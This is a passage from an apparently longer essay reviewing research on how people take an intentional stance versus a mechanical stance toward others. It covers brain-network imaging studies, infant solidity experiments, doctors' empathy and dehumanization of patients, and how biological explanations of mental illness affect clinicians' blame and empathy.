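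This is good evidence that the two kinds of problem have opposite effects on the brain. Jack and colleagues also infer that physiology limits people's ability to think in both ways at once. The experiment supports that conclusion less strongly, because the problems were about different things. Nobody had to think about Sue first as a girl with a guilty conscience and then as a body balanced on a chair. Perhaps the brain works one way for a story about a family and another way for a story about a flare, but could do both for a single person if the task required it. A fairer test would keep Sue on her chair in both conditions, and ask some students whether her mother knows what she is doing and others whether the chair will tip over.

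The social problems also mixed beliefs with feelings. Jack and colleagues had taken stories about false beliefs from an earlier study and added emotional and moral content. A student can answer the question about Sue by working out only what her mother knows, but he will probably also think about Sue's guilt. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell which part of the task suppressed the mechanical regions.

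The researchers who proposed the opposing domains hypothesis suggest that the phenomenal stance, which attributes feelings to others, raises activity in the default network and suppresses the task-positive network, whereas the intentional stance uses both. A poker player who coolly works out what his opponent believes has to reason about her mind and plan his next move, so on this model he needs both networks. They therefore don't think that the intentional stance excludes the mechanical stance. *Why Do You Believe in God?*, which restates the hypothesis, describes a conflict between analytic thinking and moral concern, and contrasts this with Simon Baron-Cohen's emphasis on a conflict between analytic thinking and working out what others think.

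During the seven seconds in which the students answered, the task-positive network was no longer below its resting level, even when the question was about somebody's emotions. Jack and colleagues suggest that forming a picture of a person competes with forming a picture of a mechanism, but that once people have formed either picture, they can use it with both networks active. If they are right, the coach may have to consider the goalkeeper's expectations and her knee separately, but he can draw on both when he decides how to train her.

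People can also switch quickly. *Antagonistic neural networks underlying differentiated leadership roles*, which applies the hypothesis to managers, describes ordinary adults as able to use either network flexibly, depending on the task. But one way of thinking may persist after the task ends. Jack and colleagues cite a 2007 experiment by Small and others in which people who had just worked on mathematical problems gave less to charity when they saw a picture and story of someone in distress. This would matter to doctors, who have to reason about a patient's body and respond to her distress in the same visit, although doing mathematics differs from reasoning about the body of the person who is suffering.

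### Asking why and how about the same photograph

The psychologist Robert Spunt has developed a task that comes closer to showing one person in two ways. In the version described in *Validating the Why/How contrast for functional MRI studies of Theory of Mind* (Spunt and Adolphs, 2014), 29 adults saw each photograph of a hand movement or facial expression twice. They answered one question about why the person was doing something, such as whether he was helping someone, and another about how he was doing it, such as whether he was lifting something.

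The same photograph produced different brain activity depending on the question. "Why" questions produced more activity in regions in the middle of the frontal lobes and other areas that people use to think about minds. "How" questions produced more activity in parts of the parietal lobes, towards the top and back of the brain. Participants took an average of 909 milliseconds to answer "why" questions and 794 to answer "how" questions, and all were faster with "how". The differences in brain activity remained after Spunt and Adolphs accounted for speed and accuracy, and a shorter version of the task gave similar results with 21 new participants.

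The subject matter can't explain these differences, since the photographs were the same. But a "how" question doesn't require the mechanical stance. Participants could answer "Is the person smiling?" by looking at the face, without considering the nerves and muscles that produced the smile, and "lifting something" describes what a person is doing as well as how his arm moves. The main comparison was also between "why" and "how" rather than between each question and rest, so it doesn't show that either question suppressed the regions used for the other. Participants answered one question about seven photographs in a row before moving on to the next question, so they never had to think about why and how together.

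The task also casts doubt on the idea of a single network for thinking about minds. Ten of the participants also took another common test, in which they read stories about people with false beliefs. Only two regions responded reliably to both tests, and these made up about a tenth of the active area in each. Within the regions that researchers usually associate with thinking about minds, two versions of the why/how task produced very similar patterns of activity, with an average correlation of 0.72. The patterns for the why/how task and the false-belief test were almost uncorrelated, at 0.02.

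Working out what Sue's mother believes and working out why a man is smiling both involve taking the intentional stance, but they may use rather different brain processes. *Organization of the human cerebral cortex estimated within individuals* also supports this possibility, since it divides the default network into parts that respond differently to tasks about minds and tasks about memory. There may therefore be no single answer to whether the intentional stance suppresses the mechanical stance, because it could depend on which mental states someone is thinking about.

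### People as animals, people as machines

Researchers can also hold the subject constant and change how a story presents a person. In *Seeing human*, Jack, Dawson and Norr (2013) used the psychologist Nick Haslam's distinction between dehumanising people by likening them to animals and dehumanising them by likening them to machines. In the first of two imaging experiments, participants saw pictures and heard stories that implicitly likened humans to animals or machines, or contrasted them with either. In the second, participants saw pictures of humans, animals and machines without stories.

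When the material presented people as human, activity was relatively high in the default network and relatively low in the task-positive network, as the opposing domains hypothesis predicts. The dehumanising stories didn't simply reverse this pattern, and which network changed more depended on the comparison. Oddly, stories that likened people to animals differed from stories that contrasted them with animals mostly in the regions for mechanical reasoning rather than those for thinking about minds.

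Jack, Dawson and Norr conclude that the networks play opposing roles in creating moral concern. Their results also seem to show that one network can change a good deal while the other changes little, unlike the two sides of a see-saw, to which researchers have compared them. Someone might therefore be able to think of a person more mechanically without thinking less about her mind.

Reduced activity in the social regions doesn't show that someone has taken the mechanical stance either. *A Process Account of Dehumanization* describes findings that the medial prefrontal cortex, which people use to think about others, is less active when they look at members of groups they see as both cold and incompetent, such as drug addicts or homeless people. But a commuter who takes no interest in the mind of a man asleep in a doorway probably takes no interest in how his body works either.

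### Do babies expect people to be solid?

If the two stances depend on separate systems that suppress each other, babies might apply the rules for physical objects to toys but not to people. Kuhlmeier, Bloom and Wynn (2004) tested this in *Do 5-month-old infants see humans as material objects?*, using the rule that things move along unbroken paths. Suppose a block goes behind one screen and a block comes out from behind another, but nothing crosses the gap between them. An adult would conclude that there are two blocks. Five-month-olds seem to conclude the same, since they look longer, apparently in surprise, when only one block turns up afterwards.

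The infants didn't react this way to films of people walking. They looked at one person for about as long as at two, whether or not somebody had crossed the gap. Kuhlmeier and her colleagues concluded that young infants understand objects in one way and people in another, and that they may realise only as they develop that people are objects too. The researchers admitted that a null result has to be treated with caution. Infants who look equally long at one person and two may have no expectation, or they may have found the films confusing.

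Saxe, Tzelnic and Carey (2006), in *Five-month-old infants know humans are solid, like inanimate objects*, tested infants on a different rule, that one solid thing can't pass through another. Eighteen infants repeatedly saw a toy train move along a track and pass behind a small panel, and 16 saw a human hand and arm do the same. The experimenters then put a wall on the stage. A short wall left the track clear, but a long one blocked it behind the panel. The train or hand still appeared on the other side, so with the long wall in place, the train or hand seemed to have passed through it.

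The infants looked at the train for an average of 12.3 seconds when it seemed to have passed through the wall and 8.7 seconds when the track was clear. The averages for the hand were nearly the same, at 11.7 and 8.5 seconds. So they seem to have expected a hand to be just as solid as a train.

Several explanations could reconcile the two experiments. Perhaps infants think people are solid but can vanish and reappear elsewhere. Saxe and colleagues find this unpromising, because someone who could do that could also get past a wall. Perhaps infants treat a hand as an object but a whole person as something else, though most of the evidence that infants see human actions as having goals comes from experiments with hands. The best explanation is that infants know people often take roundabout routes. A mother who leaves by one door and comes back through another hasn't jumped through space, so her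 baby has no reason to count two mothers. In the hand experiment, the arm stretched back across the stage and there was no way round the wall.

Saxe and colleagues point out that a baby could identify the same thing as both an agent and a material object if separate brain systems responded to different features of it. One identification would rule out the other only if one system inhibited the other. The hand experiment is evidence that infants still apply the rules for objects when they see something human. But the hand was open and slid along a track without reaching for anything, so the infants may not have been thinking about a goal. The experiment would have been a better test of whether infants can take both stances at once if the hand had been reaching for a toy.

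### Networks that work together

In an experiment by Ramsey and Hamilton (2011), participants watched an actor search for a hidden object. When the actor searched the same place repeatedly, activity fell in a brain region that responds to hand actions. When he searched where the object was rather than in the empty place, activity rose in regions that people use to infer mental states. Ramsey and Hamilton conclude that brain networks for objects, actions and minds work together when people interpret someone's actions.

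Williams, Numssen and Hartwigsen (2022), in *Task-specific network interactions across key cognitive domains*, argue that the picture of a single default network always opposed to the task networks is too simple. They scanned 22 people during tests of attention, word recognition and understanding what a comic-strip character believes. They describe networks that overlap and interact differently from task to task, and interact more as the task becomes more complex. Jack and colleagues had allowed for some of this by accepting that a task's demands can override one network's tendency to suppress the other.

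The largest body of evidence comes from *A Quantitative Review of Brain Activation Maps* (Kranewitter and Schurz, 2025). It compared scans from three groups of earlier studies: 57 in which participants mostly worked out beliefs, intentions or traits, 73 in which they mostly observed or shared pain and emotions, and 58 that combined the two. It then compared these with 64 studies in which people interacted with someone else, for example in games of trust. The default network was active together with control networks, which include part of the task-positive network, in every group except the one in which participants mostly worked out beliefs, intentions or traits.

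Kranewitter and Schurz found that the studies of beliefs and intentions mainly involved the default network, while the studies of pain and emotion involved a mixture of networks for attention, control and vision. This is nearly the opposite of what the model proposed by Jack and colleagues predicts. In that model, thinking about feelings suppresses the task-positive network and cool reasoning about beliefs recruits it, so the studies of emotion should show the default network working largely alone. Some of the discrepancy may have arisen because participants in many of the studies of emotion were looking closely at pictures.

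However, the review doesn't show that people can take both stances at once. A map that pools dozens of studies can include two regions that were never active at the same time. More importantly, none of the tasks required participants to think about a mechanism. The control and attention networks help with many demanding tasks, such as doing sums or finding a face in a crowd, so their activity during a game of trust doesn't mean that the player is thinking of her partner as a machine. For the same reason, a fall in their activity while a student reads about Sue's guilt doesn't prove that he can no longer think mechanically about her.

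A better experiment would ask questions that require both stances. Suppose Sue is standing on a chair with a loose leg, and the jar is almost out of reach. To predict whether she will fall, someone has to judge how far she will lean, given how badly she wants the sweets, and how far she can lean before the chair tips over, a kind of judgement parents make within seconds.

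## How do doctors treat a patient as a person and as a machine?

Doctors use both stances in their ordinary work. Suppose a retired postman called Walter sees a heart specialist because his chest hurts when he walks up the hill to his allotment. One of the arteries supplying his heart is partly blocked, and he will need an operation to route blood around the blockage.

### From the first question to the operation

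The doctor asks Walter what has been happening, and he says that the pain comes on when he climbs and goes away when he sits down. She treats this as evidence about his heart, which needs more blood when he climbs than when he sits. He adds that it's nothing really and that his wife made him come. The doctor suspects that he is afraid of what she might find, so she asks again and learns that the pain now comes on when he makes the bed. She has to consider what Walter wants to hear before she can rely on his report as evidence about his artery.

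When a doctor examines a patient by touch, she uses her hand as an instrument for finding lumps and rough patches, and she may concentrate so hard that she is unaware of the rest of the patient. The philosopher Havi Carel and Jane Macnaughton, who works in the medical humanities, describe this in *How do you feel?* (Carel and Macnaughton, 2012). People have criticised doctors for such narrow concentration, but Carel and Macnaughton think the skill depends on it, as a pianist's does. The same doctor warms her hands first, because she knows that cold ones are unpleasant. Carel and Macnaughton say she oscillates between examining an object and meeting another person. They see no inconsistency in this, because a human body can both feel and be felt.

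One of their examples suggests that a doctor may use both stances at once instead of switching between them. When the doctor presses on a painful spot, she may feel the patient's muscles tense before he speaks. She learns from that one movement both where the trouble is and that she is hurting him.

Next she explains that the surgeon will take a length of vein from Walter's leg and sew it in place so that blood can flow past the blockage. She is describing a mechanism, but she is telling Walter so that he can reason about it. She leaves out the names of the stitches and mentions that he won't be able to dig for some time, since she knows he cares about his allotment. A mechanic explains a repair to a car's owner in much the same way, but here the explanation is for the person whose body is being repaired.

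Walter then has to consent. His agreement should depend on what he has learned, so that he might have refused if the risks had been much greater. If he nods only because a sedative has made him drowsy, he hasn't consented. In *Enemy or friend* (Keller, Ludwig and Huber-Lang, 2023), three German clinicians contrast a shared decision, which doctor and patient reach by discussing the arguments, with a written form on which the patient only answers yes or no. A signature on the form doesn't show whether Walter had reasons for signing it.

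Walter is unconscious during the operation, so nobody can reason with him. The surgeon treats his heart as a pump and the vein as a tube. But Walter's earlier decisions still limit what the surgeon may do. If he has refused a blood transfusion, for instance, the surgeon can't give him one merely because his blood pressure is falling.

The doctor can change stance so often without contradiction because the two stances usually explain different things. The blocked artery explains why Walter's chest hurts on the hill, and his fear explains why he waited six months to see a doctor. In Malcolm's example of the man on the ladder, by contrast, both explanations were about the same climb. Both stances can also help explain a single act when an illness affects the mind, as when a feverish patient pulls out his drip. Psychiatrists face such cases far more often than heart surgeons do.

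### The doctor as mechanic

Even if the two stances are logically compatible, a doctor who spends all day treating arteries may stop seeing patients as people. James Marcum, a philosopher at Baylor University, makes this complaint in *Biomechanical and phenomenological models of the body* (2004). In what he calls the biomechanical model, the body is a machine made of separate parts, and the doctor is a mechanic who mends or replaces them. Marcum traces the model to Descartes and credits it with open-heart surgery and the management of childhood leukaemia. But he thinks it is largely responsible for patients' feeling that their doctors lack compassion.

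In his most striking example, from a television documentary, a team of doctors is checking on Barbara, who is paralysed in all four limbs. She tries desperately to tell one of them that she is short of breath, but he doesn't hear her at first because he is watching the monitors. When he does hear, he tells her she is all right, since her blood oxygen saturation is 100 per cent.

The doctor plainly failed to treat Barbara as someone with something to say. He may also have done a poor job of treating her as a machine. People can be short of breath even with plenty of oxygen in their blood, so her complaint was evidence about her body that the monitor couldn't provide.

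Marcum prefers a model based on phenomenology, the philosophical study of experience. On this model, illness is a disruption of someone's life as well as a fault in a body part. Someone with a broken arm takes much longer to comb their hair, and for Walter, being ill means he can't get up the hill. The doctor should therefore ask what the illness has stopped him from doing and what it means to him. Marcum adds that a patient can heal in this sense by coming to terms with his condition, even if nobody can cure the diseased part.

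Marcum's account of what doctors miss is more persuasive than his explanation of why they miss it. He relies mainly on other philosophers and on patients' accounts, and doesn't compare doctors who hold the biomechanical model with doctors who don't. Some of the behaviour he criticises doesn't follow from the model. He says that biomechanical physicians rarely greet their patients with a handshake, but a doctor who thinks of the body as a machine can still shake hands. Lack of time may matter as much as the model. Keller and colleagues say that the share of physicians' working hours spent on direct patient care has fallen from 25 to 13 per cent.

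### Watching a needle go in

If medical work changes how doctors see people, the change might show in their responses to other people's pain. Yawei Cheng, Jean Decety and others looked for this change in a 2007 experiment with doctors who practise acupuncture. According to *Expertise Modulates the Perception of Pain in Others* (Chou, Cheng and colleagues, 2008), the researchers scanned 14 doctors with at least two years' experience of acupuncture and 14 people with none, matched for age and education. Everyone watched three-second clips of a needle pricking somebody's hand, foot or mouth area, or of a cotton bud touching it.

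When the needle went in, the people without experience showed more activity than the doctors did in the insula and the anterior cingulate cortex, which also respond when people are in pain themselves. The doctors showed more activity in parts of the frontal lobes. They rated the pain at about 3 on a 10-point scale, while the others rated it at about 7, according to HealthDay's *Brain 'Switch' Helps Doctors Deal With Patients' Pain*.

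A scanner is too slow to show whether the doctors shared the pain briefly and then suppressed the feeling. Decety, Yang and Cheng (2010), in *Physicians down-regulate their pain empathy response*, therefore recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 15 doctors of internal medicine and 15 people with no medical training as they looked at similar still pictures. In the people without medical training, the needle and the cotton bud produced different responses about a tenth of a second after the picture appeared, and again about a quarter of a second after that. The researchers link the first difference with automatically sharing a feeling and the second with evaluating it. They found neither difference in the doctors.

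| Average rating on a 10-point scale | Doctors | Others |
|---|---|---|
| How intense was the pain? | 3.28 | 6.56 |
| How unpleasant was it? | 3.02 | 6.33 |

Decety and his co-authors conclude that doctors learn to damp down their response to other people's pain at a very early stage, which spares them distress and leaves them freer to help. They also warn that doctors may underestimate pain as a result. But the doctors in the experiment scored about the same as the other participants on questionnaires about empathy and sensitivity to pain, and every participant could identify which pictures showed something painful.

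The doctors may have given lower ratings because they knew more about needles. *The Influence of Medical Professional Knowledge on Empathy for Pain* describes a similar experiment, in which medical professionals again gave acupuncture lower pain ratings, although their empathy scores were no different. An acupuncture needle is very fine, so 3 may be a more accurate rating than 7. If so, the doctors understood the patient's experience better than the others did. Neither Cheng's experiment nor Decety's shows whose ratings were more accurate, because the researchers didn't compare them with what the people in the pictures felt.

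The scans also don't show that the doctors had switched to the mechanical stance. In the 2007 experiment, the regions that were more active in doctors included two that people use to think about other minds. The doctors may have been thinking about the patient's pain instead of sharing it.

It is also unclear how much of the difference training causes, since people who don't mind needles may be more likely to become doctors. *Medical education and distrust modulate the response of insular-cingulate network* reports that medical students rated other people's pain lower the further they were in their studies. But this was largely because new students' ratings were unusually high. Advanced students rated pain about the same as people with no medical education did, so they may only have lost the alarm they felt as beginners.

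The participants in all of these studies looked at pictures or clips and had nobody to treat. *Doctors can feel their patients' pain* (Harvard Gazette, 2013) describes an experiment that was closer to a consultation. The researchers first applied painful heat to doctors' forearms to find which brain regions responded to the doctors' own pain. The doctors then treated patients' pain with an electronic device that they wrongly believed worked. The researchers concluded that doctors share their patients' pain, at least when they are trying to relieve it.

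### Useful and harmful dehumanization

Omar Sultan Haque and Adam Waytz have studied anthropomorphism, in which people see minds in machines. In *Dehumanization in Medicine* (2012), they examine the reverse, dehumanization, which they define as denying that someone has a distinctively human mind, whether by ignoring his feelings or his ability to plan and choose. They give six causes of dehumanization in hospitals and think that three of them help doctors do their work.

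| Cause | Example | Useful? | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | Staff all wear white coats and patients all wear gowns | No | Let staff wear their own professional clothes |
| Patients' loss of agency | A patient is too ill to plan or choose | No | Treat patients as partners in decisions |
| Dissimilarity | Staff call someone "a diabetic" | No | Say that he has diabetes |
| Mechanization | A doctor thinks of a patient as organs and tissues | Yes | Begin case discussions with a sentence about the patient's life |
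| Reduced empathy | A surgeon damps down her feelings while operating | Yes | Teach doctors when empathy helps and when it gets in the way |
| Moral disengagement | A doctor sets aside her guilt at causing pain | Yes | Attach a photograph of the patient to scans and records |

Haque and Waytz compare the useful forms to strong drugs, which doctors should use in small doses and for specific purposes. A surgeon may need more empathy in her office than in the operating theatre. They base this advice partly on the supposed competition between brain networks for social and mechanical thinking, which is weaker support than they assume. They also cite a study by Vaes and Muratore, in which health workers who attributed more emotion to a terminally ill patient were also more exhausted and less engaged with their work.

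One experiment that Haque and Waytz describe suggests that doctors can do without some of this distance. Turner and Hadas-Halpern gave some radiologists scans with a photograph of the patient's face attached, and others scans without one. The radiologists who saw a face wrote longer reports and made more accurate diagnoses. If thinking about a person interfered with thinking about his body, the photographs should have made the diagnoses worse. This was a single experiment, presented at a conference in 2008, and its results may not apply to surgery, where the doctor has to cut into someone.

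Another problem with calling mechanization a form of dehumanization is that setting aside an assumption is different from denying it, as Dennett argued about the desk calculator. A surgeon sewing a vein into place isn't thinking about Walter's allotment, but she would agree that he has one and wants to get back to it.

Another experiment they describe comes closer to denial. Participants imagined being either a senior surgeon or someone of lower rank, such as a nurse, and chose a treatment for a patient. Those in the senior role chose a more painful treatment and described the patient as colder and less sensitive. Since the participants were only playing a part, the result may reflect their idea of how a senior surgeon behaves.

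Haque and Waytz admit that there was very little research on what dehumanization does to patients. Roupa, Patelarou and colleagues (2025) added some in *Measurement of Dehumanization, Self-Dehumanization, and Empathy as Mediating Factors Among Healthcare Professionals*, a survey of 1,150 staff in 14 Greek public hospitals, 71 per cent of them nurses and the rest doctors. The average score for seeing patients as machine-like was 3.07 on a scale from 1 to 7. Staff with higher scores reported more burnout (correlation 0.197) and gave lower ratings to the quality of their own dealings with patients (correlation −0.283).

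In the survey, staff who treated patients more like machines tended to be more burnt out, the opposite of what one would expect if doing so protected them. The relationship is weak, as the correlation of 0.197 accounts for only about 4 per cent of the variation in burnout. Burnout could also come first, with exhausted nurses distancing themselves from patients to protect themselves. The researchers questioned everyone only once, so they can't say which came first, and they didn't ask the patients about the care they received.

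### Detached concern and engaged curiosity

According to Guidi and Traversa (2021), in *Empathy in patient care*, "detached concern" became the ideal of medical professionalism in the 1950s and 1960s. A detached doctor is committed to helping her patients but doesn't become emotionally involved with them.

There are good reasons for detachment. Walter would not want his surgeon's hands to shake because she felt sorry for him. A doctor who is fond of a patient may be slow to consider the worst diagnosis, and one guided by her feelings may do more for the patients she likes. Guidi and Traversa, who criticize detachment, report its supporters' view that it helps doctors regard all patients as equally deserving of care. *Walking a fine line* describes supporters' fear that too much empathy wears doctors out and makes them less effective.

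Detached concern differs from the mechanical stance. A doctor can restrain her feelings and still ask what her patient believes and wants, just as Dennett's chess player can reason about an opponent without any warmth. Barbara's doctor didn't need to share her distress to listen to her.

Guidi and Traversa reply that detachment has spread from the operating theatre to the whole of medicine, so that doctors learn to ignore feelings they ought to notice. They cite many studies that associate empathy with better results for patients and more satisfied doctors. In one, which Haque and Waytz also mention, diabetic patients did better if their doctors scored high on a test of empathy, even after the researchers allowed for age, gender and insurance. Such studies show that empathy and good care are correlated, but both may result from a doctor having time to listen.

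Jodi Halpern, a psychiatrist who writes on medical ethics, proposes that doctors replace detachment with "engaged curiosity", an emotionally engaged interest in how things look to the patient. She advises medical students to say "tell me what I'm missing" to patients instead of "I know how you feel".

Halpern developed the idea partly from a case she was involved in. A woman in her fifties had just had her second leg amputated when her husband told her he was leaving her for someone else. She felt her life was over and refused the dialysis that kept her alive. Within a day, her doctors agreed that her future was hopeless and increased her morphine, and she died. They had ignored that she had felt just as hopeless after losing her first leg and had recovered. She was also a successful artist, and her friends were keeping vigil outside her door.

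The woman's despair distressed these doctors so much that they adopted it as their own, and Halpern thinks they acted partly to relieve their own anxiety. She points out that they would never have accepted a patient's diagnosis of her own body without checking it. They needed to treat the woman's hopelessness as a belief about her future, ask what it was based on, and consider whether it was true.

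The case therefore counts against simply sharing a patient's feelings at least as much as it counts against detachment. A cooler doctor might have asked the right questions. Halpern replies that patients give fuller answers to doctors who seem moved by what they hear, so a doctor who feels nothing may never learn what she needs to know. She accepts that the right approach varies. Someone with a sore throat may want only a remedy, and a teenager talking about drugs may trust a doctor more if she shows no emotion. Halpern tells doctors who say they have no time for curiosity that patients usually finish speaking within ninety seconds if no one interrupts them.

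## What changes when a mental illness is explained by the brain?

Walter's doctor used the two stances to explain different things, but when someone has a mental illness, people often use both to explain the same behaviour. Suppose a woman, Nadia, has stayed in bed until noon every day for a month. Her sister says Nadia sees no point in getting up because she expects to fail at whatever she tries. Her psychiatrist says Nadia has depression and explains it in terms of chemicals in her brain. When a man who has sworn off heroin takes it again, his brother may say he wanted relief and told himself that once wouldn't matter, while a doctor may say the drug has altered his brain.

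Both explanations of Nadia's behaviour could be true. Depression may make her expect to fail, and staying in bed makes some sense if she expects that. In Malle's terms, the depression would then be part of the causal history of her reason. But if she wanted to get up, saw every reason to do so and still couldn't make herself move, the illness would have bypassed her reasons, as the epileptic discharge did when the man's foot flew out. Even Nadia may find it hard to tell which has happened. Her sister needs to know, because arguing with Nadia about her prospects won't help if her beliefs about them aren't keeping her in bed.

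### Dave's bankruptcy

Few doctors today believe that the mind is separate from the brain. Miresco and Kirmayer suspected that mental health professionals still reason as if it were. For *The Persistence of Mind-Brain Dualism in Psychiatric Reasoning About Clinical Scenarios* (2006), they sent a questionnaire to all 270 psychiatrists and psychologists in McGill University's psychiatry department and analysed 127 replies.

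The researchers wrote nine short cases by combining each of three conditions with each of three acts. The conditions were a manic episode brought on by antidepressants, narcissistic personality disorder and heroin dependence. The acts were spending all one's money, catching HIV by knowingly having risky sex, and stabbing one's wife. In one case, a 37-year-old called Dave thinks he is extremely important and can't keep a job because he finds his employers incompetent. He befriends a chief executive at a fitness club, and goes bankrupt paying for expensive dinners and joining the executive's golf club.

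Each clinician read three cases. They rated how far the man had acted intentionally, whether he could have stopped himself, and how responsible and blameworthy he was, and they answered questions about compensation. These answers were so closely correlated that the researchers averaged them into a single responsibility score. The clinicians also rated how important neurobiological, psychological and social factors were in explaining what he did. The researchers analysed the first, second and third cases separately, which gave three correlations for each pair of ratings.

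| Ratings compared | Correlations |
|---|---|
| Psychological causes and responsibility | 0.44 to 0.57 |
| Neurobiological causes and responsibility | −0.53 to −0.60 |
| Psychological causes and neurobiological causes | −0.35 to −0.50 |

The more clinicians explained the man's act by his brain, the less they explained it by his psychology and the less responsible they held him. Ratings did not differ significantly between psychiatrists and psychologists, or between the 46 participants who had guessed the hypothesis and those who hadn't.

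The inverse correlation between ratings of biological and psychological causes is weaker evidence of either-or thinking than it seems. Miresco and Kirmayer picked the conditions because they expected clinicians to see the mania as biological and the personality disorder as psychological. Antidepressants had triggered the mania, so even someone who thinks every mental event is an event in the brain has good reason to rate biology higher in that case. If the cases differ in this way, the ratings will be inversely related even if no clinician thinks one kind of cause excludes the other.

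For the heroin cases, clinicians gave both kinds of cause similar ratings, near the middle of the scale. They may have had an integrated view of addiction or wavered between two opposed views. Miresco and Kirmayer favour the second interpretation, partly because neither rating was high, but admit that their design can't distinguish between the two.

Mossman and Morse suggested another explanation for the responsibility scores in a letter, which was that clinicians were judging how capable each man was of thinking rationally. Someone in a manic episode may be unable to weigh up what a dinner will cost him, and this would make him less responsible whatever had caused the episode. *Drs. Miresco and Kirmayer Reply* calls this an intriguing idea for further research, but answers that the inverse relation between the two kinds of cause still shows a dichotomy. That doesn't explain why responsibility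 varied, and Mossman and Morse's explanation is at least as plausible. If it is right, the clinicians were sensibly asking whether each man could respond to reasons.

### Textbook depression and Dan's depression

Woo-kyoung Ahn, a psychologist at Yale, and two colleagues reported in 2009 that clinicians place disorders on a spectrum from bodily to mental, with schizophrenia nearest the bodily end. Clinicians mostly thought of each disorder as either biological or psychosocial, not as a mixture. *Are You a Closet Dualist* (2025) describes related work by Ahn and others, in which clinicians assumed that patients whose disorder has a biological origin are less likely to benefit from psychotherapy. That assumption is false. A conversation changes the listener's brain, as Dennett pointed out about arguments, so a disorder that begins in the brain may still respond to psychotherapy.

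In an experiment by Berent and Platt, cited in the same paper, the condition stayed the same and only the evidence for it changed. People thought depression was more likely to be innate and unchangeable if it showed up in brain activity than if it showed up in a behavioural test. This is better evidence of a confusion than the McGill cases. Any depression presumably makes some difference to the brain, so detecting it with a scan doesn't show whether the person was born with it.

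The way someone describes a disorder also affects how biological it seems. Kim, Johnson and colleagues (2017), in *The effect of abstract versus concrete framing on judgments*, summarise their earlier experiment with practising clinicians. Some descriptions were general, such as a disorder that involves losing interest in activities the person used to enjoy, while others were about one person, such as Dan, who no longer enjoys golf or long drives in the country. Clinicians judged the disorder to be more biological and less psychological when the description was general, and had more faith in medication for it. Other people had judged the two versions to be essentially equivalent.

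Kim and her co-authors then ran five experiments with laypeople and found much the same, even for ordinary behaviour such as Allen's staying calm in a figure-skating competition. So the effect doesn't seem to come from medical training, in which students read about brain chemistry in general terms and about psychology in case histories. Perhaps people find it easier to take the intentional stance when they know some particulars. It is easier to guess why a man has lost interest in golf than why someone has a "diminished interest in most activities". A psychiatrist might therefore think of depression as a brain disease when she reads a journal in the morning, but see it differently when she meets Nadia that afternoon.

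### Do clinicians feel more for a patient with a faulty brain?

In three studies of American psychiatrists, psychologists, social workers and other mental health clinicians, Lebowitz and Ahn found that biological explanations made clinicians less sympathetic to patients (*Effects of biological explanations for mental disorders on clinicians’ empathy*, 2014). One might expect more sympathy if clinicians hold patients less responsible for what their brains cause.

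The clinicians read descriptions of fictitious patients whose symptoms fitted a disorder that the text didn't name. Each description came with a passage that explained the symptoms either by genes and the brain or by events in the patient's life. The researchers varied which passage went with which patient. The clinicians then rated how well 18 adjectives described their feelings about each patient. Six of the adjectives, such as "warm" and "compassionate", measured empathy, and another six, such as "upset" and "disturbed", measured the clinician's own distress.

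In the third study, every passage gave four factors from one kind of explanation and one from the other. A mainly biological passage might list four facts about the patient's genes and brain and add that someone close to her had died.

| Clinicians | Disorders | Explanations | Drop in empathy when biological (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 | Schizophrenia, social phobia | Wholly one kind | 0.52 |
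| 105 | Depression, obsessive–compulsive disorder | Wholly one kind | 0.42 |
| 106 | Depression, social phobia | Mainly one kind | 0.30 |

The drops in the table are calculated from the published test statistics and show the average difference relative to how much it varied between clinicians. They are moderate, and smallest where the explanations were mixed. Medical doctors reported less empathy than the other clinicians overall, but biological explanations lowered it in both groups. Biological explanations also made clinicians more doubtful that psychotherapy would help. That doubt could affect which treatment a patient gets, even though drugs and psychotherapy work about equally well in most cases of depression, according to *Where do “chemical imbalance” beliefs come from* (2025).

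Lebowitz and Ahn suggest that a biological explanation presents the patient as a system of interacting mechanisms, a form of dehumanization that Haslam describes as likening people to machines. This may be right, but both kinds of passage gave causes. The death of Nadia's mother, like a gene, would be a cause of her staying in bed, not her *reason* for doing so. The studies therefore don't show that clinicians feel less for people whose behaviour they explain by causes rather than reasons. They compared causes inside the patient's body with events in her life, many of them sad. A clinician may simply have felt sorry for someone who had lost a parent or suffered as a child.

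The distress ratings only partly rule this out. Clinicians generally found the two kinds of passage equally upsetting, but people can feel compassion for a widow without being upset themselves. No group read about the symptoms without an explanation, so the biological passages may have lowered empathy or the life histories may have raised it. The clinicians were also reporting their feelings about people they had only read about. A doctor who feels less warmth may still question a patient carefully, as supporters of detached concern would expect.

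### Less blame and more pessimism

Many more experiments have tested the public. In 2013, Kvaale, Haslam and Gottdiener published two meta-analyses on "biogenetic" explanations, meaning those that cite genes, the brain or biology in general. One covered 28 experiments, and the other covered 25 studies that measured people's existing beliefs. Loughman and Haslam (2018) summarise the results in *Neuroscientific explanations and the stigma of mental disorder*. In the experiments, biogenetic explanations led people to blame patients less, but also to see them as more dangerous and less likely to recover. The explanations didn't affect how much distance people wanted to keep from patients. In the studies of existing beliefs, people who favoured such explanations also blamed patients less and thought them more dangerous, but they wanted more distance from them.

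Loughman and Haslam wondered whether brain explanations would do less harm than genetic ones, since people may know that brains can change. Their meta-analysis included only brain explanations, such as a brain disease or a chemical imbalance. Seven of its 26 studies were experiments, and all seven compared a brain explanation with a psychosocial one.

| Outcome | Experiments | Effect of brain explanation (standard deviations) | 95% confidence interval |
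|---|---|---|---|
| Blame | 4 | −0.24 | −0.73 to 0.26 |
| Desire for social distance | 3 | 0.22 | 0.01 to 0.43 |
| Perceived dangerousness | 4 | 0.25 | 0.04 to 0.47 |
| Pessimism about recovery | 5 | 0.32 | 0.06 to 0.59 |

Brain explanations seem to be no better than the rest. They made people more pessimistic, more fearful and more inclined to keep their distance. Loughman and Haslam also conclude that these explanations don't reduce blame, but the experiments don't establish this. The estimated reduction in blame is about as large as the increases in distance and fear, and the interval is so wide that the true effect could be a large reduction or a modest increase. The studies of existing beliefs support their conclusion better, because they found a correlation close to zero (0.04) between brain explanations and blame, though those results also varied a great deal.

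Haslam and Kvaale explain why blame can fall while fear and pessimism rise by appealing to essentialism, the belief that members of a category share a hidden and fixed essence. Someone who thinks schizophrenia is a hidden, fixed defect won't blame a man for having it, but will expect him to have it for life and see him as a different sort of person from everyone else.

Loughman and Haslam mention another possibility, less dependent on essences. People may think that a man with a faulty brain can't control what he does, and so might do anything. This fits Dennett's account of how we predict one another. A woman who thinks her neighbour acts on his beliefs and desires can expect him not to attack her, because he has no reason to. If she decides that his brain controls him regardless of his reasons, she can no longer rely on his lack of a reason to attack her.

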